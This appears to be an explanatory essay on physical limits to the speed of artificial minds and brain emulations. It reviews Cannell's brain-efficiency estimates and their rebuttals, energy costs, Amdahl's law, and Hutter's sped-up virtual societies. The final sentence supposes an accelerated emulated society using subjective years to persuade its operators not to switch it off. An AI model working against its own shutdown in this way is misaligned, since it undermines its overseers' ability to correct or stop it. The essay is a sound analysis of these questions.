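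Cannell treats each synaptic event as a multiplication with a precision of up to about 8 bits. An analog device represents a number by an amount of charge, and it needs about 100,000 charge carriers to reach this precision despite random noise. At about a tenth of an electronvolt per carrier, all the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes up to another watt. The brain's 10 watts would then be only about ten times the minimum for a machine of its size.

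People can recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second. Each stage of processing in the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only a dozen to a hundred stages in a row. Cannell infers that the brain uses close to the fewest stages possible, and that a newly designed mind could save little time by skipping some. But the evidence comes mainly from vision, and Cannell accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

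Cannell concludes that no superintelligence on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate. Both machines could still be far faster than a living brain. Cannell calculates that even at the brain's very low voltages, electronic circuits could switch about a thousand times faster than neurons.

The joint limit of 1.7 million assumes a machine no more efficient than the brain, so it would hold even if Cannell were completely right about energy per event, but the limits that require much better efficiency, such as the 68 million at the Landauer bound, would not. Cannell's view that wires use energy in proportion to their length would also support the lower figure of 390,000 for machines without optical links.

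### The replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, argues that Cannell presents engineering difficulties as laws of physics. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and its owner could in principle recover the energy that set it moving.

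DaemonicSigil also points out that multiplication doesn't have to be analog. Cannell's figure for an 8-bit analog multiplication is about 6,000 electronvolts, while erasing the 16 bits of input takes at least 0.32. Cannell answers that this minimum ignores how engineers build multipliers. A simple digital multiplier has about 350 logic gates. If each gate erased one bit at the Landauer bound, the total would be about 6 electronvolts. At Cannell's figure of one electronvolt for a reliable bit, it would be 350 electronvolts. Neither total includes the wires, but both are well below 6,000.

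Cannell replied that the claim had always been limited to conventional computers, which erase information and lose energy in their wires, and agreed to say so more clearly. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised a prize for checking Cannell's argument, at first found that reply convincing. He wrote in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* that DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might do better.

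The objections to Cannell's account of wires are harder to answer this way because they concern ordinary electronics. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile loses energy when it copies the bit from the one before. This model gives a minimum of about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimetre of wire.

The physicist Steven Byrnes disputes this in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He gives the example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a picosecond, so the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so none of them has to overwrite an old bit with a new one.

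*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a commenter's counterexample to Cannell's minimum. The commenter, spxtr, considers a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt of signal enters at 5 gigahertz, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. With ordinary thermal noise, the cable's theoretical capacity is about 160 billion bits per second. At that rate, the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The example shows that the minimum is not a law of physics, but not that chip designers could match the cable's efficiency, because such a cable is far too thick for a chip.

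Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view. After the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably wrong, though he still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the Landauer bound, and mentions that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert similarly notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. These views fit the estimate that the brain uses about 70,000 times the minimum energy per synaptic event.

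In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a commenter accepts Cannell's figures but denies that they matter much, suggesting that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Energy efficiency limits how much thinking each kilowatt-hour can support, but an operator with enough money can buy more kilowatt-hours. The larger size would reduce speed, however. If the factory were 100 metres wide and worked as a single mind with the brain's relative delays, signal delay would limit it to k = 30,000. It could be very powerful and still fast, but not a million times faster than a person.

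### Why effective compute is not speed

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that there is room for AI to improve by about 24 orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth, and by about 33 using all the energy of the Sun. They describe the work as a rough research note.

The published estimates are expressed in effective compute, which counts better software and better chips as additional computing power. It adds up three kinds of improvement, none of which is a measure of how soon a chain of thought finishes.

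| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | What increases |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | what a system learns from a given amount of computing |
| Chip technology | about 6 | operations per joule |
| Chip production, energy on Earth | about 5 | the number of chips that can run |
| Chip production, energy from the whole Sun | about 9 more | the number of chips that can run |

The software estimate of 13 orders of magnitude starts from a comparison of the computing needed for training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and assumed, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10²⁹. The difference is a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude. The other eight come from better data and from algorithms better than the brain's. A system that needs less computing to learn doesn't necessarily answer questions faster.

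The chip figure is based on the Landauer bound. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erased bits per operation, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for current chips. A more efficient machine can be smaller and therefore faster, but the joint limit on speed grows only as the cube root of efficiency. A machine three million times more efficient could therefore run only about 140 times faster.

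More chips mainly allow more copies of a mind, or a larger mind. Chips powered by all the Sun's light would also have to be spread across a large part of the solar system, so a signal between them could take many minutes.

The note is about how much AI systems could do in total, and effective compute is a reasonable measure of that. Misreading the 24 orders of magnitude as a speed factor would give k = 10²⁴, far above every limit in the table.

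### What speed costs

The cost of running an emulation should at first be proportional to its speed. Hanson's site for *The Age of Em* says this probably holds for at least a factor of a million above and below human speed, because of the brain's parallel structure. Suppose a processor takes 10 microseconds to update one neuron. At human speed (k = 1), each brain step lasts a millisecond, so one processor can update 100 neurons in turn, and the brain's 86 billion neurons need 860 million processors. At k = 2, each processor has time for only 50 neurons, so the emulation needs twice as many. Running it costs twice as much per hour but produces twice as much thought, so the cost of a given amount of thought stays the same.

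In this example, power rises in proportion to speed only up to k = 100, when every neuron has its own processor. Going faster requires either splitting each neuron's work across several processors or using faster circuits. Faster circuits need a higher voltage, and a machine spread out for cooling needs longer wires, so each thought takes more energy. Once a reversible machine runs fast enough that leakage is negligible, its power rises more than proportionally with speed, because the energy for each thought also rises.

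At ten cents per kilowatt-hour and the brain's energy per event, the electricity for a year of thought would cost about $18 at any speed in the proportional range. An emulation running at k = 10⁶ would use $2,000 of electricity an hour and complete 114 years of thought in that hour. At the Graphcore simulation's energy per event, the electricity for one hour of thought would cost $1,200.

At very low speeds, an emulation's cost also stops falling in proportion to its speed, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. Halving the speed halves the computing the emulation needs but not the memory that stores its brain. If that memory costs a thousandth as much as computing at k = 1, the two cost the same at k = 1/1,000, and halving the speed again would save only a quarter of the total.

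Above the range where price is proportional to speed, the price rises more and more steeply as speed approaches the maximum. Hanson has guessed that this maximum could be as high as a billion times human speed, about ten times the highest limit in the table. But he expects most emulations to run at around 1,000 times human speed, which is well below all the heat limits.

### Waiting for the outside world

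Milan quotes Bostrom's description of what a high speed could achieve. At k = 10,000, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At k = 10⁶, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since a four-hour afternoon would give the first emulation four and a half years of thinking time. But the emulation could finish that quickly only if the thesis needed nothing except thinking. A botanist may still have to wait for plants to grow.

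Amdahl's law applies to such projects as it does to parallel processors. Suppose a project takes five years, four spent thinking and one on experiments. At k = 1,000 the thinking takes a day and a half, and at k = 10⁶ about two minutes. Either way, the project still takes about a year, which is only five times faster. People can cause the same kind of delay. At k = 10⁶, a colleague who takes ten seconds to answer a question keeps the mind waiting for almost four months of its own time.

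Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if only the thinker speeds up, it gets less information from the world for each hour of thought. It can reflect more on every observation, which should lead to better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of evidence. If the world sped up instead, the thinker would have more information for each decision and less time to think about it.

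A fast mind could still speed up its work in the outside world. It could run many experiments at once, and might need fewer of them if it spent years of its own time planning each one. It could also use smaller equipment, because a robot arm a thousandth the length of a human arm completes the same movement in a thousandth of the time if its parts move at the same speed in metres per second. Hanson expects emulations with small bodies to want faster minds for this reason.

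Some work needs no experiments. A mathematician can prove a theorem by thought alone, and a programmer can write much of a program before running it. Engineers can replace some tests with simulations. Drexler's sapphire machine has optical links to engineering simulators and to molecular machines that build only the finished designs for a final test.

Simulation has a drawback for a very fast mind, because computers do not speed up with it. A processor that does a billion steps in a row each second gives a mind at k = 10⁶ only 1,000 steps per second of its own time, about as many as the first electronic computers gave their users in the late 1940s. A simulation that takes an hour would seem to take 114 years. Using more processors would help only with steps that can run in parallel. The mind would often do better to solve a problem by reasoning, as scientists did before computers, than to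 calculate the answer.

Hutter quotes a well-known argument for runaway progress, in a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, so once AIs do the work, each doubling halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

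The limits in the table would stop this process, but starting from k = 1, the AIs would not pass 1.7 million until the twenty-first doubling, less than two minutes before the four years were up. The assumption that only thinking takes time matters far more than these limits. If a factory needed three months to make each new generation of chips, 21 doublings would take more than nine years. From the fifth doubling on, manufacturing would take longer than design, and most of the designers' extra speed would be wasted unless they found a faster way to make chips.

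### A society that speeds up together

A fast mind can avoid waiting for others if its whole world runs at the same speed. Hutter imagines speeding up a society of emulated people and their virtual world equally. Conversations, meals and sunsets would last as long as before by the people's own clocks, and they could detect the change only by looking at the world outside, where everything would seem slower. Hutter writes that outsiders would seem slow "but not dumber".

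Extra computing power could instead add more people to the virtual world without speeding up any of them. Hutter thinks a larger society might make more inventions per year of outside time, though not necessarily more intelligent decisions.

Outsiders would soon find the accelerated society hard to follow. They could record it and study it in slow motion, but would fall further behind. At a speedup of k = 10⁶, a historian working at human speed would need a million years to watch a recording of one calendar year from a single point of view. The insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but could tell them things only as fast as a human brain can take them in.

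Such a society could make rapid progress in mathematics, art, law or software without waiting for anyone. Hutter notes that some things, such as discovering new physics, would be harder there. A virtual world contains only the physics its makers put into it, so its scientists would still need experiments outside, which would seem a million times slower to them than to a human scientist.

Members of a sped-up society would not feel that they were living faster, but they would have more time to prepare for outside events. If the operators announced that they would switch off the machine in a year, a society running 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) would have a thousand subjective years to persuade them not to.
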